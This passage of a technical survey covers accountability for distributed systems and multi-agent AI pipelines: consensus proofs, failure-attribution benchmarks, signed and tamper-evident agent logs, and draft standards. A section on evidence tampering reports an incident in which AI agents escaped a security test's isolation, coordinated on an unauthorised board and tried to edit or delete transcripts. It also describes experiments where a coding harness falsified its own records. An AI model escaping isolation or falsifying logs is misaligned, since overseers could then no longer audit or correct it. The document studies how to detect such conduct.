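*Polygraph*, by Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, presented the first consensus protocol designed to be accountable. After a disagreement, every correct node eventually holds proof against at least a third of all nodes, however many are faulty. No protocol can guarantee more, since a third is enough to cause a disagreement and any other faulty nodes can stay silent. A protocol also cannot guarantee proof against even one culprit before the second, conflicting decision. A blockchain using Polygraph handled more than 10,000 transactions per second on 80 machines spread around the world.

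The ABC transformation is simpler, and it works with any consensus protocol for networks with unpredictable delays. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues describe the basic idea in *As easy as ABC*. Each node runs the existing protocol, but before acting on the result, it signs a message of the form "confirm 15%", sends it to everyone, and waits for matching confirmations from n − t nodes. If two correct nodes still end up with different figures, at least n − 2t nodes signed confirmations for both, which is again two culprits when n = 4 and t = 1.

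Because each correct node confirms only once, the investigator doesn't have to reconstruct views and locks, or even know how the inner protocol works. The full version of ABC adds two rounds in which every node messages every other. But if too many nodes are faulty, the correct ones may wait forever for confirmations, and ABC then produces no proof against anyone.

### Confiscating the deposit

Many blockchains attach a penalty, called slashing, to these proofs. Their nodes, called validators, put up a deposit known as a stake, and the system destroys some or all of it if somebody presents proof of misbehaviour, typically two conflicting votes signed by the same validator. A stake can be slashed only while it is locked up, so the proof must arrive before the validator withdraws the stake.

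The usual argument for slashing is that a validator needs accomplices to carry out an attack. Without a penalty, it could sign two conflicting blocks and see whether others join in, but slashing would take away its stake for doing so.

*Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) shows how self-interested validators can get around this. They first register their willingness to attack through a program on the blockchain. Registering doesn't break the double-signing rule, so it creates no evidence. If too few register by the deadline, there is no attack and nobody loses anything. If enough do, they sign conflicting blocks, keep every slashing transaction out of the chain, and withdraw their stakes. They can avoid the penalty because it takes effect only once the validators themselves approve a block containing it.

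In Chung and Liu-Zhang's model, no self-interested validator can do better by departing from this plan, however small the gain from the attack is compared with the stake. The attack takes more voting power than causing a disagreement does, and the model leaves out the fall in the currency's value that might follow. The proofs against the attackers remain valid, but an outside authority, such as a court, would have to act on them.

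Slashing still works against careless operators. Chung and Liu-Zhang note that a common cause of slashing is running several copies of a validator with the same key. Two conflicting signatures therefore prove that a validator broke the rule, but not that anyone intended to.

### When the nodes stop deciding

A consensus protocol can also fail by making no decision at all. Faulty nodes can cause this by withholding votes, but a missing vote leaves no signed evidence and may only be late. *Babylon* (2022) proves that without additional trust assumptions, no proof-of-stake blockchain can guarantee that the nodes responsible for a stall will be identified, even if the network is reliable.

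*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and two coauthors, 2025) shows that faulty nodes can be identified after a protocol stalls if fewer than half of the nodes are faulty and the network works properly more than half of the time. It also proves that neither condition can be relaxed for standard protocols.

In this protocol, each node publishes signed records of the messages it has received. The other nodes use these records to work out which votes each node should have cast but didn't. When the network is working, correct nodes never blame each other, and because they are the majority, no correct node is blamed by a majority. When the network is down, a majority may blame any node, including a correct one.

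The investigator therefore examines many periods of stalling together. The simplest rule would convict any node that a majority blamed in more than half of these periods. This rule never convicts a correct node, but faulty nodes can escape conviction by taking turns misbehaving. The full rule first discards periods in which the majority blamed fewer than n/3 nodes, and periods whose blamed nodes overlap too little with those of other periods. The remaining periods include all those in which the network worked, which are the majority.

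The majority blamed at least n/3 faulty nodes in each working period and at least n/6 in each of the others, so it blamed an average of at least n/4 faulty nodes per period. Since fewer than n/2 nodes are faulty, the majority must have blamed at least one of them in more than half of the remaining periods, and the investigator can convict that node.

This is weaker proof than two conflicting signatures because it rests on the testimony of a majority. If most nodes are faulty or the network is worse than assumed, it may convict a correct node. It is also slow. With the settings that Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden consider plausible for the internet, a transaction has to be stuck for tens of hours before it counts as a violation. *BlueBottle* (2025), a blockchain design, requires cryptographic proof of equivocation after a disagreement, but after a stall it accepts a majority's testimony that a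 node was unresponsive.

### What an agent could be forbidden to sign

The ABC paper by Civit and colleagues defines a proof of culpability as a set of messages, signed by one node, that a correct node could never have sent together. All these convictions except those for silence fit that definition. Such a proof is therefore possible only if the protocol's rules forbid that combination of messages.

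Sheng and colleagues found a case in which their procedure would have convicted a correct node. HotStuff's original rule allowed a node to vote for the value it was locked on even if the leader's certificate was out of date. A correct node could commit to 15% in view 1, properly move its lock to 12% in view 2, and vote for 12% in view 3 on a certificate from view 0. The procedure would have treated that vote as abandoning 15% without justification. They fixed this by forbidding the vote in view 3, which did not affect the protocol's ability to reach agreement.

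Agents can follow rules of this form too. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), agents pass parts of a task down a chain, and an honest agent signs at most one message for each step. If an agent signs two different messages for the same step, those messages prove equivocation. Suppose the writer in the revenue-note pipeline signs two versions of the note for the same step, sending the checker one with 15% and investors one with 12%. Anyone who holds both signed versions can convict the writer without knowing the true figure.

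*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that vote on a shared answer. Each honest agent signs at most one fingerprint of an answer per round, and a valid result needs signatures from a quorum.

Developers would have to add the signatures first. Messages in A2A, a standard for communication between agents, currently have no fields for protecting their integrity, according to *Signed but Not Safe* (2026). Developers would also have to plan for retries. If an operator restarts a stalled agent, it may well give a different answer. If the software signed both answers as the same step, an innocent agent would look like an equivocator, much like a validator whose operator runs two copies of it. Developers could avoid this by numbering each attempt.

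A rule against contradicting oneself does not cover most of the errors in the revenue note. The analyst that mistakes a rise of 12 million for 12% signs the wrong figure once and never contradicts it. If the writer changes the analyst's 15% to 12%, the two signed figures conflict, but different agents signed them. Convicting the writer requires another rule, that it must copy figures unchanged.

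## How accurately can a failed run be traced to one agent?

If an agent signs a wrong figure only once, it leaves no contradiction for an investigator to find. Someone has to read the trace, the record of messages and actions in that run, and work out where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. They usually give the trace to a language model, called a judge, and ask it to name the agent responsible and the step where that agent erred. To score the judge, they need failed runs whose culprit they know, but they disagree about what makes an agent the culprit.

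### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the task and built a dataset for it called Who&When. They look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Let τ(i,t) be the run that results from replacing agent i's action at step t with a correct one, keeping the earlier steps and letting the later ones adjust. The candidates are

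C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0}

and the decisive error is the candidate with the smallest t.

Suppose the analyst in the revenue-note pipeline mistook the rise of 12 million for a percentage. If it had computed 15%, the writer would have written 15%, so the analyst's step is a candidate for the decisive error. The checker's step is also a candidate if a rejected note goes back for correction. The analyst acted first, so its error is the decisive one.

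Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that a program assembled for each task, and they average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists, and average 51.6 steps. Human annotators assigned the labels by reading the logs, so each label is their opinion of what a correction would have achieved.

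Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of presenting a log to the judge:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge sees one more step at a time and stops when it thinks the decisive error has occurred.
- **Binary search.** The judge picks the half of the log that contains the error, then the half of that half, and so on. A log of 50 steps takes about six such choices.

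The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Naming the agent is easier because a run has many more steps than agents. A judge can also name the right agent but the wrong step, so the step score better measures whether it identified what went wrong.

### Newer judges on the same failures

Newer models alone have not solved the problem. *DeFA* (2026) gave the same 184 logs, all at once, to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The three models named the right agent in about 62% of runs but the exact step in only 14.7% to 17.9%. Their answers fell within three steps of the label in 60.9% to 72.8% of runs, but this looser test is easy to pass in a short run, because three steps on either side of the label make a window of seven, which covers most of a run of eight or nine steps.

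Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, got much better results by changing what the judge reads. Their program works backwards from the final result. It links two steps if one agent assigned work to another, or if an unusual number, identifier or phrase appears in both. The judge then receives detailed records of the linked steps and a short overview of the rest. The table gives results for all 184 runs.

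| Judge | What the judge read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Whole log, with the all-at-once method of 2025 | 61.4% | 9.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Every agent step in full, with CoLFA's instructions | 57.6% | 39.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | CoLFA's selection | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Whole log, with the all-at-once method of 2025 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | CoLFA's selection | 69.6% | 46.2% |

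Under CoLFA's instructions, the judge considers whether an action was wrong given the agent's task and the information it had at the time. With these instructions, a GLM-5.3-Flash judge found the right step four times as often, even without any selection of what it read. This accounted for most of the gain on steps, so the low scores of 2025 were partly due to how researchers phrased the question.

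All the judges in the table also received the correct answer to the task. A developer debugging a test case may have that answer, but an investor who doubts the revenue note does not know that the true figure is 15%.

*LongRCA Bench* (2026) is a harder collection of 1,140 runs, averaging 156 steps, that failed without anyone planting an error. People reviewed every label. Luo and colleagues tested judges on these runs without giving them the correct answers. Given a whole run at once, GLM-5.3-Flash found the exact step in 1.1% of runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 1.4%. CoLFA, the best method in this comparison, raised these rates to 23.6% and 21.8%, and judges using it identified the right agent in about 52% of runs.

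A judge that can see which steps are connected still has to decide which of them introduced the error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example involving a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer. That agent introduced the error while using a correct source, just as the writer does when it turns the analyst's 15% into 12%.

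Guo and colleagues therefore have a model audit each handoff between steps and decide whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing one or repaired one. A judge then reads these findings together with the whole trace. Across five sets of failed runs, 1,228 in total, the judge named the exact step at fault 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than when it read the trace all at once without the audit. It was not given the correct answers. Telling the judge only which steps depended on which gave mixed results.

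### Recording what each agent saw

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Such a log may show that the analyst wrote 12%, but not whether it had received the parent company's figures or the subsidiary's. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the 184 failures in Who&When and found that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably identify the agent at fault from outputs alone.

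The TraceElephant dataset has 220 failures from three systems: Magentic-One, a system that assembles teams automatically, and a software-engineering agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate participants. For each step, it records the model's output and the instructions, earlier messages and tool results the model received. It also includes the overall design of each system.

The best judge that worked from the recorded trace, which it could search for details as needed, named the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs and the system description, its scores fell to 54% and 17%. They report the benefit of the full trace as 22% for agents and 76% for steps, but these are relative gains, equal to about 12 and 13 percentage points.

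Withholding the correct answer lowered the agent score from 65.9% to 59.1% and the step score from 30.3% to 26.1%. When the judge had the correct answer and could also rerun parts of the failed system, the step score rose to 33.3%.

A useful log has to record the prompt as the language model received it. A log like PeerReview's would preserve the messages that an agent received from others, but the software around the model also inserts instructions, selected history and tool results into the prompt, and these may not arrive as messages from another agent.

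### Planted errors

Labelling failures by hand is slow. The alternative is to cause them deliberately, so that the responsible agent is known from the start. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some step and introduces an error there. It keeps the run only if the final result then changes from success to failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). The collection, published in July 2026, contains 12,326 such failures covering text, images and video.

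The dataset is less suited to pipelines than its size suggests. Of its 6,257 text runs, *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) counts only 1,750 that involve several agents. *LongRCA Bench* reports that the runs average 7.5 steps and that people reviewed only 100 of the labels.

Planted errors also provide enough examples to train a specialised judge. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a small model trained on successful runs with an inserted fault and on failed runs in which replaying a step with a correction revealed the culprit. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the model was built from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained on about 2,500 labelled runs. On Who&When, AgenTracer beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18%.

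A trained judge may learn to detect signs of the planting instead of the error itself. In Who&When Pro, Liu and colleagues plant an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run resume. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in 311 runs of an agent that moves household objects around in a text game, the resumed steps contain no recorded reasoning. Picking the last step that has any reasoning therefore finds the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs, without using the content of that reasoning.

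GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 did not use this shortcut, and found the right step in 56% to 59% of the runs. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning, the smaller model's score fell by at least 97 percentage points and the larger one's by at least 30, while the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by no more than 9.

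The wording of a planted error can also reveal it. In 3,276 runs of another system in Who&When Pro, a simple classifier found 95.2% of the errors by looking at the words of each step in isolation. Finding a real mistake usually requires checking steps against each other, which this classifier could not do.

Results on AFTraj, a dataset that mixes planted and natural failures, show how misleading this can be. A similar classifier and GPT-4.1 each found the right step in 50.3% of the dataset's 163 test failures, but the classifier did better on the planted errors (65.7% to 48.1%) and GPT-4.1 did better on the natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). Xu and Gao caution that the two groups also contain different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap.

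This objection applies less to AgenTracer's result, because the failures in Who&When arose naturally, so a judge cannot score well by recognising planted text. Scores on natural failures are therefore a safer guide for developers choosing a judge.

### Three definitions and three verdicts

Planting an error shows which change made the run fail, but not which agent should have prevented the failure. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues identify the culprit by finding the earliest step from which every feasible continuation ends in failure. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it, so the blame falls on that agent.

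Chen and colleagues shift the blame to a later agent only if checking was explicitly that agent's responsibility. Without this rule, this definition would push blame towards the end of almost every run, since a language model might always notice an earlier mistake by luck.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea of a single right answer. Three experts independently marked every step that they thought helped cause the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. The experts disagreed partly about what the agents should have done. For example, one expected a web search where another accepted writing code. The paper's dataset, MP-Bench, keeps all the marked steps and ranks them by number of votes.

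The table below applies the three approaches to the revenue note. As before, the checker skipped the recomputation its instructions required. The last column lists agents an expert could reasonably mark.

| What went wrong | Who&When | TraceElephant | MP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst took the rise for a percentage | Analyst | Checker | Analyst, writer, checker |
| The retriever fetched the subsidiary's filing | Retriever | Retriever | Retriever, analyst, checker |
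| The writer changed 15% to 12% | Writer | Checker | Writer, checker |

The retriever is still at fault under TraceElephant's definition because recomputing from the wrong filing would have confirmed the 12%. If the analyst's prompt had included a sentence requiring it to confirm the company's name, the analyst would be at fault instead, even if every agent behaved exactly as before.

A developer who wants fewer wrong figures should start with the agent that Who&When blames, and one who wants to know why the safeguards failed should start with the agent that TraceElephant blames. If the agents belong to different companies, the choice of definition may decide which company pays, so the companies would need to agree on one before a run fails.

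People agree more often when asked a narrower question. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for conversations with a user and 0.67 for long programming tasks. On a similar scale, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step before they discussed the uncertain cases. Some of the disagreement that In and colleagues found comes from leaving the question open, because they deliberately gave their experts no guidance on what a correct run should look like.

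They argue that models seemed bad at attribution only because earlier datasets accepted a single answer. In their test, a model reads each run three times and ranks the steps by how often it blamed them. The ranking is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting the steps with the most expert votes at the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the runs of a hand-built system, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter runs of automatically assembled teams, where a random ranking scored 0.31.

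These scores show that models can find steps that experts consider bad, but not that they can identify which of those steps decided the outcome. Someone who has to repair or replace one agent needs to know which step did.

Allowing for several faulty agents also makes scoring harder. Xu and Gao tested GPT-4.1 on Aegis, a dataset where the task is to identify all the faulty agents in a conversation. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct sets, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, and blaming every agent scored 49.2%. The two differed clearly only in the share of sets that were exactly correct, which was 20.7% for GPT-4.1 and 1.5% for blaming every agent.

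### Errors between agents

Some failures fit none of the three definitions because the problem lies in how the agents work together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues include such problems in MAST, their taxonomy of multi-agent system failures. According to In and colleagues, MAST's 1,600 runs are labelled with a failure type only for the run as a whole, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a judge finds the right step. The dataset card for *Who&When Pro* (2026) lists three coordination errors among its 17 types: delegating work badly, failing to communicate, and relying too much on other agents.

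TraceElephant gives a rough idea of how common coordination problems are. Orchestrators and planners, whose job is coordination, were responsible for 18% to 29% of its failures. They often divided the task wrongly, chose an unsuitable agent or combined the work badly. The true share of coordination problems could be higher, because annotators had to attribute each failure to a single participant, so a misunderstanding between two specialists is recorded as the fault of one of them.

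Suppose the revenue-note pipeline also had an orchestrator, which sent the retriever a request for "the latest filing" that did not specify the parent company or the subsidiary. The retriever fetched the subsidiary's filing, and the analyst did not check which company it was for. Any of the three could have prevented the wrong figure, and none broke a stated rule. Under Who&When's definition, the orchestrator is at fault, only because it acted first.

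Judges are especially likely to miss such early mistakes. In Magentic-One, where failures cluster in the first steps, Chen and colleagues found that judges identified the right step in only 8% of cases when it fell in the first third of the run, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look reasonable until a later step fails, whereas a late error tends to leave visible evidence, such as conflicting information or a failed command.

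## What do signed logs prove about a chain of agents?

The judges that look for the agent at fault treat the trace as an accurate account of the run. Usually only the harness, the software that runs the agent, writes the trace. It assembles the prompt, sends it to the language model, carries out the model's tool calls, and records what happened. A signature protects this record against later editing, but it doesn't show that the record is complete or true.

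### What to record

A PeerReview node can log its inputs and leave a witness to recompute the outputs. A language model may not give the same output twice for the same input, so an agent's log must also contain the full reply, along with the exact prompt, every tool call with its result, and the model version, which the provider may replace between the failure and the investigation. The log must also reference each message the agent acted on, so that investigators can match the analyst's input to the retriever's output.

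*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes logging eight fields for every action. The examples here come from a run of the revenue-note pipeline in which the analyst mistook the rise of 12 million for a percentage.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent: the action the model proposed | Calculate 92 − 80 |
| Policy evaluation: the rules applied to the proposal, and their result | Calculator calls allowed |
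| Human approval | None required |
| Execution: the command that ran | 92 − 80 |
| Effects: what came back or changed | 12 |
| Context provenance: fingerprints of the sources and earlier outputs used | Fingerprint of the filing |
| Code provenance: fingerprints of the agent's software and tools | Version of the calculator |
| Delegation provenance: who asked for the work, and with what authority | Link to the requesting agent's log entry |

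The format records intent and execution in separate fields because a harness may run something other than what the model proposed. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it. If the analyst had done the sum without a calculator, the log would therefore contain only the wrong result.

Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. In a test on synthetic logs, all the entries returned by a query for delegation events were relevant, compared with fewer than 8% of those returned by a plain text search. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model.

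### Which histories do the signatures settle?

Suppose the four agents belong to different owners, sign their messages, and keep signed copies of each other's latest log fingerprints. An investigator can then distinguish a mistake by the analyst from an alteration by the writer or a later edit of the log, as under PeerReview.

In the other two histories, the analyst did write 12% first and every signature is valid, but the signatures only guarantee that the logged documents are the ones the agents exchanged. If the analyst mistook the rise for a percentage, the log contains 80, 92 and 12%, and anyone who redoes the calculation can see the mistake. If the retriever fetched the wrong filing, the calculation is correct. Someone has to notice that the filing belongs to the subsidiary, and then find out whether the retriever's instructions ruled it out.

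Agents may try to tamper with the evidence. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped the isolation of an internal security test. According to the investigators, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and there were attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not depend only on records the agents can reach.

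One remedy is to publish the log's latest fingerprint at regular intervals, for example on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues did this after every 100 events, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms. But an intruder who takes over the machine can write false entries from then on and rewrite any entries not yet covered by a published fingerprint. The recorder also cannot detect events that never reach it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals.

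### A valid log with something missing

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a party under audit cannot use its own log to show that the log is complete, however well it signs and chains the entries.

In Zhao's example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and the firm claims that a person approves every such email. The agent writes its own log and may omit emails from it, but never invents any. An auditor wants a rule that never gives a wrong verdict. The rule may return "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. If it can return neither, it returns "undecidable".

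Two possible months can produce identical logs with the same valid signatures. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with approval. In the other, it also sends email c without approval and leaves c out of the log. A rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both months. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Lodging the log's fingerprint with an outsider doesn't change this, because the fingerprint covers only the entries that the agent wrote. Sheng and colleagues' proof about message authentication codes also relies on two histories that produce the same record.

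An auditor can look for omissions in a signed log by comparing it with a record that the audited party does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway that another team runs. In Zhao's worked case, the agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The auditor still can't say whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account.

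A claim of this kind is much easier to contradict than to support. One email without an approval contradicts it, if the log of approvals is independent and complete. To support it, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any unapproved email. In the revenue-note pipeline, the operator's log could never support the claim that the checker recomputed the figures in every published note. The distributor's list of published notes would at least reveal any notes missing from the log.

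PeerReview avoids this problem because each recipient keeps the sender's signature. A pipeline owned by one company lacks this protection because that company controls every log. Some events also never produce a message between agents. If a harness discards a model's reply, for example, no other agent has a record of it.

### Twenty-eight false records

To demonstrate what could happen, Zhao cites an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on aider, a widely available coding assistant. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider's record of its own work, then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check because aider calculated each fingerprint from the false entry it had just written.

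A separate process between aider and the model kept its own ledger. It copied every request and reply, and logged every program that started and every file that changed. Dai and colleagues found all 28 falsehoods by comparing this ledger with aider's record. They counted anything that appeared only in the ledger as an omission and anything that appeared only in aider's record as a fabrication.

That test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed every rule of comparison before making the runs and gave the program one record at a time. It found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented text raised no alarm on 84 unaltered records. The researchers had needed to refine the rules because a harness legitimately adds text of its own. On an earlier set of records, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean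 records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance.

Logs can omit messages without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or one similar problem left tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 ordinary runs. In the revenue-note pipeline, the missing reply could be the one in which the analyst wrote 15%.

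Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. Language models that read these records named the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of runs, so the records were useful. But when Dai and colleagues altered one item in each record, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged only 49% of the altered copies, along with 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. A judge that scores well at failure attribution may therefore still fail to notice that a record has been altered.

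The ledger also misses some faults. In one test, Dai and colleagues had the harness change a failed software test into a passed one before either the model or the record received the result, so the copied model traffic contained the same false result. The log of programs exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because a program that fails returns a different exit code, a number that signals success or failure. Exit codes would not expose the wrong filing if a harness had swapped the parent's figures for the subsidiary's, because the retrieval itself would have succeeded.

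An operator who runs both the harness and the ledger could falsify both. The model's provider may store its own copy of each call, which could be used to check the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Their runs were short coding tasks with one agent each, so nobody yet knows how well comparing the ledger with the provider's copies works on a long pipeline with several owners.

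### Whom does a signature identify?

An agent's signature rarely comes from the language model. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the signing key belongs to the deployer, the service that hosts the agent. The deployer's software signs a fingerprint of each output, and the model has no access to the key. The signature shows that this deployer released this text. It doesn't show whether hidden instructions in a document had hijacked the agent, and proving which model wrote the text takes other methods.

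If one company runs all four agents in the revenue-note pipeline, it holds all four keys, even if each agent has its own. It could rewrite the history so that the analyst sent 12%, sign every message again, and present logs that agree with one another. Only copies held outside the company would expose this. Separate keys still help the company's own staff, because an intruder who has stolen the writer's key cannot sign as the analyst.

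Two agents, such as an analyst and a writer, may also run on the same model with different instructions. Their signatures then show which role signed a message, but an investigator who traces an error to the analyst still does not know whether to change the model or the analyst's instructions. Replacing the shared model would also change the writer.

Signed receipts can also track delegation between companies. Suppose a bank runs the writer and buys growth figures from an analyst that another firm operates. The analyst's firm signs a receipt containing the fingerprint of its output, the fingerprint of the bank's request, an expiry time, and a number that prevents reuse. A chain of such receipts records which deployer passed the work to which. Each receipt also includes its depth in the chain, so nobody can drop the earlier links unnoticed.

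A thief who steals the analyst firm's key can sign a 12% figure and attach it to any bank request the thief has seen. The resulting receipt looks valid because only the analyst firm has to sign it. Liu and Yu therefore require both companies to sign a statement that covers the bank's request and the complete receipt, and the thief cannot produce this statement without the bank's key.

The test used a small workflow in which one agent hired another, which consulted a tool and wrote an answer with a local model. Over 30 tasks, the signed version took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without any evidence. A forged claim carrying only the hired agent's signature passed under the simpler format but failed under the co-signed one. Co-signing requires the hiring company to be online, and the delegation fails if the company refuses to sign or takes too long.

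The co-signature proves that the bank agreed to this particular delegation, unless somebody has both companies' keys. It doesn't stop either company from rewriting parts of the chain that involve only its own agents, and it doesn't show that 12% was right.

A person's approval can be just as hard to establish. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of issuing one. The chat entry shows only that someone clicked under that user's account. Even a properly issued permission would not show what the person understood.

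### When only the final text survives

When people copy text out of the system that produced it, the logs may stay behind or disappear. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, implicit execution tracing, that puts evidence of which agent wrote the text into the wording itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with assigned probabilities. The method shifts these probabilities slightly in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key. Detecting the pattern takes a longer passage than a single token.

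The auditor needs a registry with every agent's key. For each agent a and each token j, the auditor calculates a score x_j(a), which measures how well the token fits that agent's pattern, and averages the scores over a window of w tokens that starts at position t:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)]

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch. The auditor marks a possible boundary between authors where that agent's lead over the runner-up changes markedly.

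In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 19% to 32% for two language models given only the plain text. Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from the failed runs in Who&When. Judges correctly named the agent at fault in up to 54% of cases with the original logs, at most 4% with the names removed, and 22% to 24% after the method restored them.

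The method cannot trace the 12% in the revenue note to its source. The writer's model generates every word of the note, including any figure it copies from the analyst, so the whole text carries the writer's pattern. The auditor learns only that the writer wrote the note. The method suits reports that join passages by several agents, provided that all the agents took part from the start. Heavy rewriting removes the pattern, and Nian and colleagues do not address agents that forge or suppress it.

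### What do the standards and the law require?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has several drafts on agents and their records but no finished standard. A working group backs one draft, which was first called *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* and was renamed *AI Identity Management System* in September 2026. According to Zhao's summary, the draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to include the action requested, but the minimum fields leave out details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the analyst sent a message, without recording the figure in the message.

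*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To find out who went wrong, each party would record its own conversations, actions, delegations and changes of permission. An independent auditing service would sign these records and register them in a public log. According to the draft, this fails if all the operators collude or if a service refuses to record what happened.

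Two individuals wrote this second draft, and it has no official standing. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group, but the IETF refused on 6 July 2026. The current version dates from September and expires in March 2027.

Another individual draft, from August, sets out a log format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires every entry to record the agent's identity and software version, the action and its outcome, the fingerprint of the previous entry, and whether the harness wrote the entry before, during or after the action. If the system refuses an action, the harness must write the entry before the action would have run, because a later entry wouldn't show that the refusal stopped anything. But the name of the model, the fingerprints of its input and output, and the signature are optional,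 so a log can follow the format and still lack most of what an investigator of the revenue note would need.

None of these drafts creates a legal duty. Zhao points out that a "must" in an IETF draft binds only those who choose to implement it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU postponed that date in July. The requirement now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that writes notes about company revenue would probably fall outside both groups.

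For the systems it covers, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a dispute over a particular action, or who should write them. A provider that ignores the requirement risks a fine under the Act, but Article 12 does not make anyone liable for the loss that a wrong output causes. An auditor's finding that an agent broke a stated policy doesn't decide liability either, as Zhao notes. If an investor lost money on the 12% figure, a court would have to apply contracts and general liability law, with the signed logs as evidence of who sent what.

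## Can an auditor check a model's output by running the model again?

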